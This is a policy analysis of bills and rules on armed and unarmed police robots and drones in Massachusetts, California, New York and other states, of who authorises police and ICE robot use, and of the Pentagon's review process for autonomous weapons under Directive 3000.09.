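Representative Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the House floor, said police would need a warrant to send in a drone or robot wherever an officer would need one to enter, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). But the bill's warrant rule applies only to robots equipped with a weapon or disrupter. It would not cover an unarmed drone filming someone's back garden, though police might still need a warrant for that under existing limits on searches. Even for armed robots, the rule requires a warrant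 only where an officer would already need one, so its main effect would be to stop police from arguing that a robot's entry does not count as theirs.

Every three months, each police agency would have to report every use of an armed or disrupter-equipped robot to the state's public safety office. The report would give the date and time, the target and objective, the legal reason, and whether the police had a warrant. The office would publish the information by 31 March each year. It would show how often bomb squads used their disrupters, but not how often officers sent an unarmed Spot robot to corner someone. The Senate's version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), would require reports on all police use of robots.

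Finally, any individual could sue over harm caused by a violation and, if they win, recover reasonable legal fees. People injured by an armed robot could use this right even though they usually cannot enforce its maker's terms of sale. They would not have to wait for a district attorney, whose office works with the police every day, to prosecute officers. But the bill does not mention the legal immunities that often protect officers and public bodies, so a lawsuit against the police could still fail.

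### The bill applied to four cases

**A police robot kills a gunman with explosives, as in Dallas.** The charge is an explosive device, so the robot is armed. The bill's exception for imminent threats covers only the destruction of property, so it would not cover killing the gunman. The officer who attached the charge would have modified an armed robot, and the officer who drove it would have operated one. Athol Daily News reported that police could use weaponised robots for "imminent threats", and Mintz gave a similar account, but neither mentioned that the target has to be property.

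A defence lawyer could argue that the House meant to exempt the police from the weapons ban in H.5444. The ban on restraint applies to people "whether or not acting under color of law", which means whether or not they are using official authority. The weapons ban in the Senate's version has the same phrase, but the one in H.5444 does not. This argument is weak, because police would not need an exception for bomb disposal if the ban did not apply to them. The lawyer could also argue necessity, a general defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. The bill neither grants nor excludes this defence, and a jury might accept it after a gunman had killed five officers.

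Police could still use explosives to open a wall. If the blast hurt someone behind it, the case would depend on whether the wall was really the target.

**A police robot delivers tear gas to a barricaded suspect.** This would also be illegal, because tear gas is a chemical irritant, but the bill does not restrict gas that officers fire from a launcher. In the Hyannis standoff, police sent in Spot and then used tear gas, which would not have broken the weapons ban if officers delivered the gas themselves.

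**Using an unarmed robot to pin someone down** is physical restraint, which the bill explicitly bans even for officials. The police exception would not apply, because it covers only robots with weapons or disrupters. An officer who may lawfully hold a violent man to the floor could therefore commit a crime by using a robot to do it, even to save a hostage. Cornering is harder to classify than pinning, because the bill does not define restraint. Police sent Spot to corner the man in Hyannis, and a prosecutor could call that an attempt to restrain him. The police could reply that the robot only stood in the way and that he was free to surrender.

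**A hobbyist builds a flamethrower robot.** This is the least certain of the four cases. Fire can kill, but the bill's definition depends on design, and a hobbyist could say the flamethrower was designed to burn weeds or melt snow. The Senate version's list of weapons includes flamethrowers, but the list in H.5444 does not. That list only gives examples, so a prosecutor could still argue that a flamethrower qualifies. If a court agreed, the hobbyist would face at least 18 months in custody for possessing the robot, even if it had never hurt anyone. Because the penalty is so severe, the Senate would do better to name flamethrowers or exclude them than to leave the question to a trial. The Robot Report noted that industry supporters of the Senate's version had specifically complained about people selling these robots.

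### After the House vote

Similar bills have come up in every Massachusetts session since 2017, Athol Daily News reported. An earlier one covered only drones and would have banned arming them with weapons that could kill or seriously injure, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that favours limits on federal power. The present approach dates from 2023 and has industry support. Boston Dynamics, the non-profit MassRobotics and the drone industry's trade association all testified for the Senate's version in July 2025, according to Mintz. A ban would require little change from Boston Dynamics, because its terms already forbid weapons, and it would also bind competitors and customers that have made no such promise.

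The Senate referred H.5444 to its Ways and Means Committee on 21 May 2026. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026), a bill-tracking record from 2 September, lists no later action, and there have been no reports of a vote since.

Massachusetts legislators can keep working until 5 January 2027, but H.5444 has few ways forward. Healy's (2026) *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* explains that new rules allow formal sessions after July for bills already in a conference committee, a six-person panel that negotiates between the two chambers' versions. Progressive Mass' *What Happened on the Last Day of the Formal Legislative Session?* adds that the chambers had to appoint the negotiators by 31 July. They had appointed none for H.5444 because the Senate had not passed its own version.

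The legislature can also pass bills in informal sessions, but any single member can block a bill there, according to Streetsblog Massachusetts' *State House Democrats flub major legislation as formal sessions end* (2024). Representative John Gaskey, the only member to vote against the bill in May, could therefore stop it if it returned to the House.

As another route, Mintz suggested adding the robot ban to a large economic development bill. That bill reached a conference committee. MASSterList's *House and Senate hustle through the last day of the old session* lists many of the unrelated measures in the two versions, including speed cameras, happy hours, a psychedelics trial and AI regulation, but does not mention armed robots. Unless the negotiators add the ban to that bill or every member lets H.5444 through, H.5444 will lapse in January and its sponsors will have to start again. Its predecessor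 also lapsed, having left the Judiciary Committee in July 2024 and made no further progress by 31 December, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024).

### California's two attempts

California came closer to enacting a ban. In 2024 both chambers of its legislature passed AB 2681, by Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, with no votes against. CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024) reproduces successive drafts of the bill, in which the fines fell from $5,000 to $25,000 in the first version to $100 to $2,000 in the last. One draft exempted every "governmental entity", which would have included the police. The final version removed that exemption and let officials use armed robots only on explosives, for related training, or to destroy property when there was a deadly threat.

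AB 2681 was more lenient than H.5444 towards private owners. It did not ban possession, and it exempted academic research, supervised robot competitions and film props without requiring a waiver. But it named flamethrowers and stun guns as weapons. It also described its training exception in words rather than by clause number, which avoided the mistake in the Massachusetts bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) supported the aim of prohibiting weaponisation but objected that the bill would also stop "beneficial law enforcement use". He gave the example of police using robots with less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects "to drive these suspects into the open" or to protect officers. Weber said late opposition had "blindsided" her, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024).

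Weber, by then state senator Akilah Weber Pierson, tried again in January 2025 with SB 93. The text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) gives the police everything Newsom had wanted for them and more. It exempts every federal, state and local employee acting within the scope of their job and does not regulate what robots governments buy or operate, so a police force could have repeated the Dallas killing without breaking it. The bill also bans only operating an armed robot, not making or selling one.

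The bill lost some of its earlier supporters over the exemption. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had backed AB 2681, attacked SB 93 at a hearing on 1 April 2025, but the committee approved it 6 to 0, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025). SB 93 failed in February 2026.

### Other states and federal law

New York's proposed bill, S3133, would ban selling, modifying or operating armed robots, and would forbid civilians to restrain people with robots. *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* (Popular Science, March 2025) reports penalties of $25,000 to $100,000. Officials could still use armed robots on explosives, or on property when life was in danger, and police would need a warrant wherever one would normally be required. Because the restraint ban would cover only civilians, police could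 pin down a hostage-taker with a robot without committing a crime, but they could also use robots that way in less urgent cases.

Two other proposals described in the same article were stricter with the police. Montana's bill would have barred anyone, including local police, from equipping robots with guns, swords or other weapons. Rhode Island's would have stopped police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, armed or not. None of these bills had passed when the article appeared.

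| Bill | What it would ban | What police could do | Penalty for a first weapons offence | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Making, modifying, selling, possessing or operating armed robots; restraint by any robot | Use armed robots on explosives and, in emergencies, property | 18 months to 5 years in custody | Passed the House; in a Senate committee in September 2026 |
| California AB 2681 | Making, modifying, selling or operating armed robots | Much the same as in Massachusetts | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
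| California SB 93 | Operating armed robots | Anything within the scope of their job | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Failed, February 2026 |
| New York S3133 | Selling, modifying or operating armed robots; restraint by civilians' robots | Use armed robots on explosives and, in emergencies, property | $25,000 to $100,000 | Not passed by March 2025 |

The bans already in force mostly cover aircraft. Under US federal law, section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without the FAA's permission. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation. The act's definition of "dangerous weapon", taken from a law on weapons in federal buildings, covers anything used to cause death or serious injury, or readily capable of causing it, except a small pocket knife.

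This definition is better than the one in H.5444 in one way, because it depends on what an object can do. A flamethrower on a drone would count even if its maker sold it for burning weeds. But some less-lethal weapons might not count, because they are unlikely to cause serious injury. The section also applies only to flying, so people can build, sell and own armed drones without breaking it. Nor does it cover armed robot dogs or the wheeled robot in Dallas.

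Several states have laws on armed drones. Wisconsin makes it a felony to operate one, with an exception for the armed forces and the National Guard. Virginia bars its state and local agencies from deploying them almost anywhere in the state. North Dakota bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones. Police in Virginia therefore have less freedom to use a small armed drone than a much heavier armed ground robot. The Texas law adopted after the Dallas killing is unusual in treating drones and ground robots alike, though it regulates the use of force and does not ban the weapon.

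### The argument over police exceptions

Few people in these debates defend a private right to arm robots. The disagreement is about the police, and mostly about less-lethal force. Newsom did not mention killing suspects with robots. Bomb disposal is not in serious dispute. The ACLU of Massachusetts' fact sheet *Responsible Robotics Act* (2024) called an earlier version of the Massachusetts bill, which had an exception for bomb squads, "balanced".

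The case for allowing less-lethal robots is that they keep officers away from people who may shoot them. This can protect the suspect too, since an officer facing a gun in a doorway may have to fire at once, while an operator outside can lose a robot and try again. If these robots were banned, police could still fire tear gas through a window or carry it in by hand, though carrying it in is more dangerous for them.

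Opponents worry about how police will use the robots. After Newsom's veto, ACLU California Action (2024) said that militarising the police widens the gap between policing and "genuine community safety", and accused him of putting "the whims of the police lobby" first. The statement focused on "killer police robots" and did not address his example of a barricaded suspect, which deserves an answer because a robot carrying tear gas raises different questions from one carrying a bomb.

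In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that a good policy must cover both drones and robots and prevent them from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers. It also wants cities and states not to buy weaponised machines. EFF considers San Francisco's 2022 policy inadequate because it bans only deadly force by robots. It also objects that a drone using force in a chaotic scene is likely to hurt bystanders by accident. This objection applies most clearly to a drone flying through a school, and less to a slow robot outside one man's locked room.

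H.5444 would meet much of EFF's standard. It covers ground and aerial robots, and its definition of a weapon includes less-lethal ones. But it would still let police own armed robots for bombs and property. Guariglia (2026) renewed the call for legislation in a late November article for EFF, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, and wrote that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. That is too sweeping, because Virginia bans armed police drones, but it fairly describes the position on ground robots in most of the country.

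The main factual question is what police would do without a less-lethal robot. The robot prevents a more dangerous confrontation if they would otherwise storm the room, but if they would wait and keep talking, it adds force to a situation that might have ended without any. Both probably happen. Newsom's one-page message gives no figures on how often police use robots this way or how the sieges end, and neither the ACLU nor EFF offers any. H.5444 would not produce such figures, because it would ban tear gas robots and its reports would cover only the remaining uses.

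A legislature could instead allow police to use robots with less-lethal weapons against armed, barricaded suspects for a few years, require a report on every case, and then decide whether to keep allowing them. North Dakota's distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons shows that legislators can write such a law, and a law like this might have satisfied Newsom. California never tried this approach and went from a bill with narrow police exceptions to one that exempted all government employees.

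The best argument against this compromise is that the distinction may not hold in an emergency. A robot that can carry a gas canister down a hallway can also carry a bomb, as the Dallas police quickly realised. A complete ban is easier for officers to remember and for outsiders to check, because any weapon on the robot is a warning sign. But H.5444 is not a complete ban either, since bomb squads would keep their disrupters and explosive charges, and some of that equipment could be turned on people. Popular Science reported that officials in Oakland, California, have discussed mounting a shotgun on a robot. H.5444 would change the consequence, since an officer who fired at a person would risk prison.

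For most police departments, the ban on restraint could matter more than the ban on weapons. Few departments arm their robots, but dozens of bomb squads and SWAT teams already use Spot, and blocking a suspect's path is an obvious use for it. The restraint ban has attracted much less debate than the weapons ban, and it has no police exception. If the Senate takes up the bill, it could let officers restrain someone with an unarmed robot when a life is at risk and require a report each time. That would allow rescues like the one in Hyannis while keeping the ban for routine arrests and crowd control.

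## Who authorises robots in policing

Where no law forbids police robots, deploying one involves three decisions: whether to acquire it, what rules to adopt for its use, and whether to send it into a particular incident. In much of the United States, the police make all three themselves. A chief buys the robot with money from the department's budget or a grant, the department writes its own policy, and a commander at the scene orders the robot in.

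Elected officials have the most influence over the initial decision to acquire a robot, because they usually control the money, but police can sometimes find money elsewhere. Isaacs and colleagues report that New York's police acquired a Spot and a K5, a wheeled patrol robot, with the proceeds of civil asset forfeiture, which lets police keep property they link to crime. The city council did not authorise or fund the robots. The same department had cancelled an earlier Spot contract in 2021 after public objections, according to The Next Web.

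Buying a robot, setting rules for its use and ordering a particular use are separate decisions, and approving one settles little about the others. A council that pays for a bomb-disposal robot may never have considered whether police can use it against a person, and a policy that allows this may not specify who can order it. Police in Dallas had a robot but apparently no rules on arming one, and the chief approved arming theirs within minutes.

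### California's approval law

California gives the first two decisions to local governing bodies. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), police need their approval before seeking funds for, acquiring or using "military equipment". Despite the name, the equipment need not come from the military or resemble anything soldiers use, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024). The act's list begins with unmanned, remotely piloted ground and aerial vehicles, whether or not they carry weapons.

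An unarmed Spot steered by an officer would therefore normally count, but a robot that patrols by itself may not qualify as "remotely piloted". The act also excludes "general equipment" that the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply agency, does not class as prohibited or controlled, and a police department could argue that this exclusion covers a robot anyone can buy.

For a city police force the governing body is usually the council, and for a sheriff it is the county's board of supervisors. An appointed body decides if no elected one directly oversees the agency. The procedure starts with the police, who write a policy describing each model, its cost and capabilities, the uses they want, the training operators need and the way residents can complain. The policy must also say who will independently oversee compliance. Police post the draft online at least 30 days before a public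 hearing. The governing body then discusses it at an open meeting, hears comments, and can approve it only by passing an ordinance (a local law). To do that, it must find that:

- No reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians.
- The policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety, civil rights and civil liberties.
- Any purchase is reasonably cost-effective compared with the alternatives.
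- Past uses followed the policy in force at the time, or the police have corrected any breaches.

The governing body must review the ordinance at least once a year and vote on whether to renew it. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, the body must withdraw approval for that type or change the policy to fix the problem. A "type" is a single model number, so a council could withdraw approval for one model of robot and keep the rest. Police who already owned robots before 2022 had to start seeking approval by 1 May of that year. If the governing body had not approved a policy within 180 days of receiving it, the police had to stop using the robots. This gives a council a way, though a slow one, to stop police from using robots they already have.

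The act also covers conversion, since police need fresh approval before they use existing equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". A new task can therefore require a vote even if the robot is unchanged. The act has no exception for emergencies. A California chief who wanted to repeat the Dallas plan would need a policy that already allowed it, because a new policy requires publishing a draft and waiting 30 days, which is impossible during a gunfight. The act sets no penalty for going ahead without approval, and leaves each local policy to describe any enforceable sanctions.

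The protection the law gives depends on how willing councils are to refuse police proposals. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*, written by campaigners who worked on the law, says that officials across the state rarely limit these proposals unless residents organise against them. It names Santa Cruz, Richmond and Oakland as places where residents won restrictions, but gives no statewide count.

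Organised opposition does not always work either. *University of Calif. Police Departments to Add Drones, Rifles* (Vaziri, 2026) reports that police at five University of California campuses received approval in November 2026 to acquire equipment including rifles and drones. Hundreds of people had signed a letter against some of the Los Angeles campus's requests. The approvals did not include funding, so someone still has to decide whether to pay for the equipment.

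California state agencies such as the Highway Patrol have to write a policy, publish it within 180 days of finishing it and send the governor a copy, but no elected body has to approve it. A bill from the California Legislature (2023) would have loosened the rules for local police by covering unmanned vehicles only if they were weaponised. Police could then have bought an unarmed Spot and used it to corner people without the council's approval. The state's guidance from October 2024 still covers unarmed vehicles.

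### San Francisco's two votes

San Francisco's debate over killer robots began when the police drafted a policy to comply with this law. They had 17 ground robots, five of them broken, and needed the policy to keep using them. Their earliest draft did not say how they would use the robots, according to the ACLU of Northern California. A later draft allowed deadly force by robot if someone's life was in imminent danger and the danger outweighed any other force option.

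The draft also let police take robots to arrests, warrant searches and "critical incidents". EFF (2022) warned that police could therefore bring armed robots to every arrest, and perhaps to protests. Police could still have used deadly force only in response to an imminent threat to life, but EFF argued that courts have often failed to enforce that standard.

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to approve a policy on police use of force through robots. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that the police had no armed robots and no plans to fit guns, but that in extreme circumstances a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building or to incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy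 chief of special operations could authorise a robot as a potentially deadly option. The statement presented the vote as letting the police carry on as before, but acknowledged that the department had no previous policy on using force through robots.

San Francisco ordinances need two votes, so opponents had a week before the second. On Monday 5 December, the three supervisors who had voted no joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. One of them, Dean Preston, complained that the public had not had enough time to comment. The 30-day notice required by AB 481 had evidently not attracted wide attention, whereas the first vote made national news.

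The next day the board reversed itself. The ACLU of Northern California says five supervisors switched sides and the ban passed 8 to 3, while the Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports a unanimous vote. Both can be right, because the unanimous vote was on the whole equipment policy, including the ban, and some officials had wanted to keep the deadly option. The board also sent the question back to a committee, so it could allow deadly robots later. The policy that took effect on 22 January 2023 states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option" (San Francisco Police Department, 2023).

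Oakland's police had dropped a similar plan in October. They had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

### What San Francisco's police may still do

The ban covers only one kind of force, and the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still allows officers to use robots to arrest people, carry out warrants and respond to critical incidents. The section on robots does not forbid tear gas or using a robot to block someone's way, although the department's general rules on force still apply.

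Even explosives are not clearly ruled out. In its 2022 statement, the department classed a charge delivered by robot as an "intermediate" use of force, which moved up a category only if it caused serious injury or death. Police could argue that a charge meant to open a door or stun someone is not a "deadly force option", even though the department admitted it could kill. The supervisors could have avoided this argument by banning robots from carrying explosives towards people.

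Another section of the policy covers two disrupters that fit on robots and use shotgun shells to fire water at suspicious packages. It groups them with door-breaching explosives under one list of authorised uses, which includes barricaded suspects and active shooters but does not mention bombs. This may be careless drafting, but a council that relies on written lists of authorised uses to control a robot also needs to read the sections on its attachments.

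The police also need less explicit permission to use a robot than to throw a stun grenade, which requires approval from a team leader, a tactical lieutenant or someone more senior. The robot section requires operators to have completed a six-week FBI course and to log each deployment, but it has no rule on who must approve them. When the supervisors removed the option of deadly force, they also removed the only rule on who could authorise a robot to use force.

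A San Francisco Police Department (2023) policy document is stricter about drones. It forbids weapons of any kind on them and bars police from using a drone "as a force option". Applying the same wording to ground robots would close most of these gaps.

### ICE buys its robot dogs

No city council voted on ICE's robots. The agency's plan to spend up to $2 million without competition, under a simplified purchasing rule for commercial products, appeared as a forecast on 27 August 2026. On 25 September ICE signed an order worth $1,304,296 with RADēCO for Cerberus, the company's version of the Spot robot dog, equipped to detect chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found from the contract record that RADēCO made the only offer and that ICE never advertised the purchase on the government's contracting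 website.

According to the forecast, the agency wanted the robot for inspection, "situational awareness" and assessing hazards, including in suspicious packages and confined spaces. But an ICE spokesperson told NHPR that the robot could also help officers "resolve incidents" without immediately sending people in. That could include a standoff like the one in Hyannis.

The buyer was ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs. The Next Web noted that the forecast listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance but did not explain why. The office is probably based there. In February 2026, ICE placed an order worth up to $1.2 million for less-lethal crowd-control weapons on behalf of the same office at Fort Benning, according to the contract database HigherGov (2026). There is no sign in the records that ICE plans to combine the two purchases, and Boston Dynamics'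 terms forbid it. Still, the people who manage the robots also manage weapons, and no outside body has to approve a new use, whereas in California a council would.

Congress had some influence because it funds ICE. In the summer of 2026 it gave the agency more than three times its annual funding, according to NHPR. That funding is little evidence of whether members wanted ICE to have robot dogs, and a $1.3 million order is too small to attract much attention in a budget debate. Members could still attach conditions to future funding or question officials about how they use the robots.

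The Secret Service has also used Spot to patrol Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home (Barr, 2026, *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs*). The ATF, which enforces federal gun and explosives laws, has issued a notice seeking software for legged robots that its tactical teams would use in "high-risk warrants". Those robots would enter buildings to search for people, which is more likely to lead to confrontation than inspecting a tunnel.

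AB 481 does not bind federal agencies, but it could affect California police who work with them. Local police need approval before they agree with "any other person or entity" to collaborate in using equipment the law covers. A police department that agreed to use ICE's robots in a joint operation would therefore seem to need its council's consent, although ICE could still use the robots in that city on its own.

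### Surplus from the Pentagon

The federal 1033 programme gives police free surplus equipment, which can include weapons and ammunition. A council that supervises its police mainly through the budget may therefore have no purchase to vote on, although federal law attaches conditions to the transfers. A free robot can still be expensive to run, since police have to train operators and pay for repairs.

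California requires police to get approval before they request equipment such as robots, including through grants and donations. Early approval matters because a council finds it harder to turn down a robot that the police already have.

| Who is buying | Who approves the purchase | Who adopts the rules |
|---|---|---|
| City police in much of the United States | The police, within their budget | The police |
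| City police in California | The city council | The city council, from a police draft |
| A California state agency | The agency, within its budget | The agency, which must publish them |
| ICE | ICE, with money from Congress | ICE; Boston Dynamics' terms require a public policy |

### Drones in schools

Campus Guardian Angel's pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida would give schools drones that can ram or spray an attacker. In its June 2026 account of the plans, EFF does not identify who approved the programmes, who flies the drones or who may order one to strike.

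Those questions need answers before the first emergency. A school board could approve the contract without deciding when the drones may hurt someone. If the pilot works for the company, a private employee might have to choose whether to hit a teenager who appears to be holding a gun. Waiting for a police commander's order would add oversight but use up the time the drones are supposed to save. The board could set conditions in advance. For example, it could allow a pilot to strike only after seeing a weapon and hearing from someone in the building that there has been a shooting. It could let the pilot use the drone's camera to guide police before either condition is met.

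AB 481 would only partly cover a California school that wanted the same service. It covers school district police, who would need approval from their governing body. It might not apply if a school hired the company directly, because neither the school nor the company is a law enforcement agency under the act.

EFF also warns that an attacker may shoot at the drone and hit people fleeing behind it, and says it is unclear whether the drones can see what is behind them. This bears on who should give the order, because a pilot looking through the drone's camera might be badly placed to judge the risk to bystanders, while an officer in the corridor or someone watching the school's own cameras might see it.

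### Who gives the order

During an incident, a police commander usually decides whether to send in a robot, regardless of who approved its purchase. Isaacs and colleagues propose extra conditions for any jurisdiction that lets robots use force, but stress that they are not recommending it. Operators should face strong requirements to de-escalate, because they are not in danger. Lawmakers could allow robots to use force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. The weapon should stay locked until a supervisor has approved its use and certified that the use follows the rules. Afterwards, independent reviewers should examine what happened and publish their findings. Isaacs and colleagues rule out autonomous weapons for police entirely.

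The lock is the most concrete of these ideas, but it would have made little difference in Dallas. The most senior supervisor had already approved the plan, and the officers set off the charge with their own detonators, which a lock in the robot's software might not have controlled. The plan would have failed the rule on replacing lethal force, though, because a bomb is at least as deadly as the sniper's bullet it would have replaced.

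Isaacs and colleagues also warn against giving robots all the powers of a human officer. Police can use force against someone who shoots at them because their lives are at risk, but nobody's life is at risk when a suspect shoots only at a robot. The man in Hyannis fired while Spot was pursuing him. By this reasoning, damage to the robot alone would not have justified shooting back, although the threat to his mother might have.

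The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, would take most of these choices away from commanders. Its founder, Barry Friedman, co-wrote the paper. The project proposes a moratorium on all force by police robots, including less-lethal force. Police could not arm a robot for use against a person, use a robot in a way likely to injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with one. Meanwhile, a task force could study the technology, consult the communities most likely to face it and propose legal changes, such as removing immunity when reckless or negligent use of a robot injures someone.

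A separate rule would stop police robots from deliberately touching people or obstructing their movement without consent, except to protect that person during a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. Read strictly, this rule would forbid the Hyannis operation, and the Massachusetts restraint ban might too. The police could argue that an armed man is a hazard to his hostage, but that reading would extend the exception to almost any dangerous suspect. A clearer rule would let a named commander approve an obstruction when someone's life is at risk.

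Commanders' orders also determine which neighbourhoods see robots most often. Two early deployments of the New York police's robot dog, one in the Bronx and one in a Manhattan housing project, drew heavy public criticism. Police may say they send robots where crime is worst, while residents there may feel more heavily policed than anyone else. Isaacs and colleagues want elected lawmakers to settle this conflict in advance, preferably at local level.

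### Does distance reduce force?

Supporters of armed robots argue that officers can be more patient when they are out of danger. Fear and stress impair judgement, while an operator in another room can wait for a negotiator or take a second look at an object that might be a weapon. Robots could also give officers a wider choice of weapons. A Taser works only at short range, which often makes it too risky to use against an armed person, but a robot could carry one closer.

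Opponents fear that people will use force more readily when they see the target only on a screen. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who said the job was "like a video game". Remote control also lets several people share the decision, which might leave each feeling less responsible. But a group watching from safety might also include someone who objects to using force.

There is little evidence for either side. In 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. In Chula Vista, California, where police send drones to emergency calls, an operator saw that a reported gun was a lighter and told officers before they arrived. The city's drone operators also resolved nearly a quarter of calls without sending an officer. These examples support using robots to see, wait and sometimes take a weapon away, but they give little support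 for arming robots, because neither machine needed a weapon.

The evidence that distance increases police use of force is no better. A military pilot's remark comes from a war, where the rules on killing are different and a pilot cannot negotiate. The ACLU of Northern California argues that robots would make police killings more likely by making them impersonal, and notes that San Francisco police killed Black people at 9.7 times the rate of white people between 2013 and 2021. This disparity is a good reason to worry about who would suffer if force increased, but it does not show that distance would increase it. Isaacs and colleagues and the Policing Project both call for more research.

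Such research would have to count how many standoffs police enter, as well as the outcome of each robot mission. Suppose police face 100 standoffs a year and use force in 40 of them. If robots reduced that share to 30 per cent, but their convenience led police into 150 standoffs, police would use force 45 times. The total would rise, as opponents fear, even though each standoff would be less likely to end in force, as supporters predict. A study would also need to compare similar standoffs, because police may save their robots for the most dangerous ones.

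For now, the case for unarmed robots is much stronger than the case for armed ones. An unarmed robot gives officers more time, a better view and a way to talk to a suspect from a safe distance. A weapon helps mainly when waiting would lead to someone's death, such as when a gunman is about to shoot a hostage. A council that wanted to allow armed robots in such cases could require an immediate threat to someone other than the robot's operator, and name the commanders who can decide that the threat exists.

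## Who authorises military use

Armed forces approve the arming of robots internally and do not need a city council's consent. Approval comes from commanders, safety engineers, lawyers and, for some autonomous weapons, a few of the most senior defence officials. International law requires many states to check that a new weapon is lawful, but each state checks its own weapons.

Suppose an American army unit buys a commercial four-legged robot to look inside buildings. Months later, soldiers mount a rifle on the robot, which an operator aims and fires by remote control. Then a contractor supplies software that picks out targets and shoots at them. American forces have already done most of this. By 2024, Marine special operations troops were testing Ghost Robotics robots carrying rifles on mounts that could detect and track people, though a person still decided whether to fire.

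| Change | Who has to approve it | Does the earlier approval still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The unit buys an unarmed robot | A commander or purchasing office | There is none |
| Soldiers add a remote-controlled rifle | Army safety authorities and lawyers | Only for the robot without the rifle |
| A contractor adds software that selects targets | Three senior officials, twice, as well as testers and lawyers | No, because it assumed that a person chose each target |
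| The contractor updates the software | Testers, and the senior officials again if the change is large enough | Only if the robot still does what they approved |

### The robot and the rifle

The purchase is the easiest step. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones on their own authority. That order concerned aircraft, but it shows how far down the ranks officers can make such decisions. The officer who approves an unarmed robot considers price, batteries and cybersecurity, and has no reason to ask whether it would be a lawful weapon.

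Mounting a rifle on a robot raises the question of whether the weapon needs a new review, even if the Army approved the rifle years ago for soldiers to carry. Testers need to know whether recoil spoils the aim, whether interference could fire a shot, and what happens to a loaded weapon when the radio link drops. Lawyers under the Army's Judge Advocate General, its most senior uniformed lawyer, review new and modified weapons. Neither the testers nor the lawyers can release the unit from its contract with the supplier. If the robot is a Spot, mounting a rifle on it breaks Boston Dynamics' terms of sale, even with military approval.

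### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on the last two steps is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive matters more now that the department's contracts with AI companies allow "any lawful use", because the department itself sets most of the remaining limits.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and could override it. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, but a person must choose the specific target or group of targets. The directive does not cover unarmed robots.

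The important change comes when new software is installed on the robot, not when a rifle is mounted on it, because the software determines whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. With the same legs and rifle, the robot is semi-autonomous if the operator taps a man on the screen and the software keeps the rifle pointed at him. It is autonomous if the operator sends it down a street to shoot anyone carrying a gun.

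Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

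At the earlier review, the weapon's sponsors have to show that:

- Commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon will keep to the time, area and other limits its commander sets, or else stop or ask for instructions.
- The design reduces the chance and the consequences of failures, including tampering and hacking.
- There is a plan for realistic testing.
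- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Plans are enough for the earlier review, but by the later one the sponsors need test results, trained operators, written procedures, controls that people can understand and a full legal review. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The officials could accept less human involvement in a weapon that shoots down missiles than in a robot that searches houses for people to attack.

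Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though they still need testing and legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Weapons under human supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones.
- Weapons under human supervision that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects.
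- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The robot could qualify for the third exemption if its software shot only at drones diving towards it while an operator watched. It would not qualify if the software also fired at the soldiers who launched the drones. The unit could not avoid review by installing an autonomous mode and promising to leave it off, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only weapons without such a mode.

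The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Legal review is still required, but three officials with different responsibilities no longer have to agree. Many needs tend to become urgent during a war, so the waiver could apply more often then.

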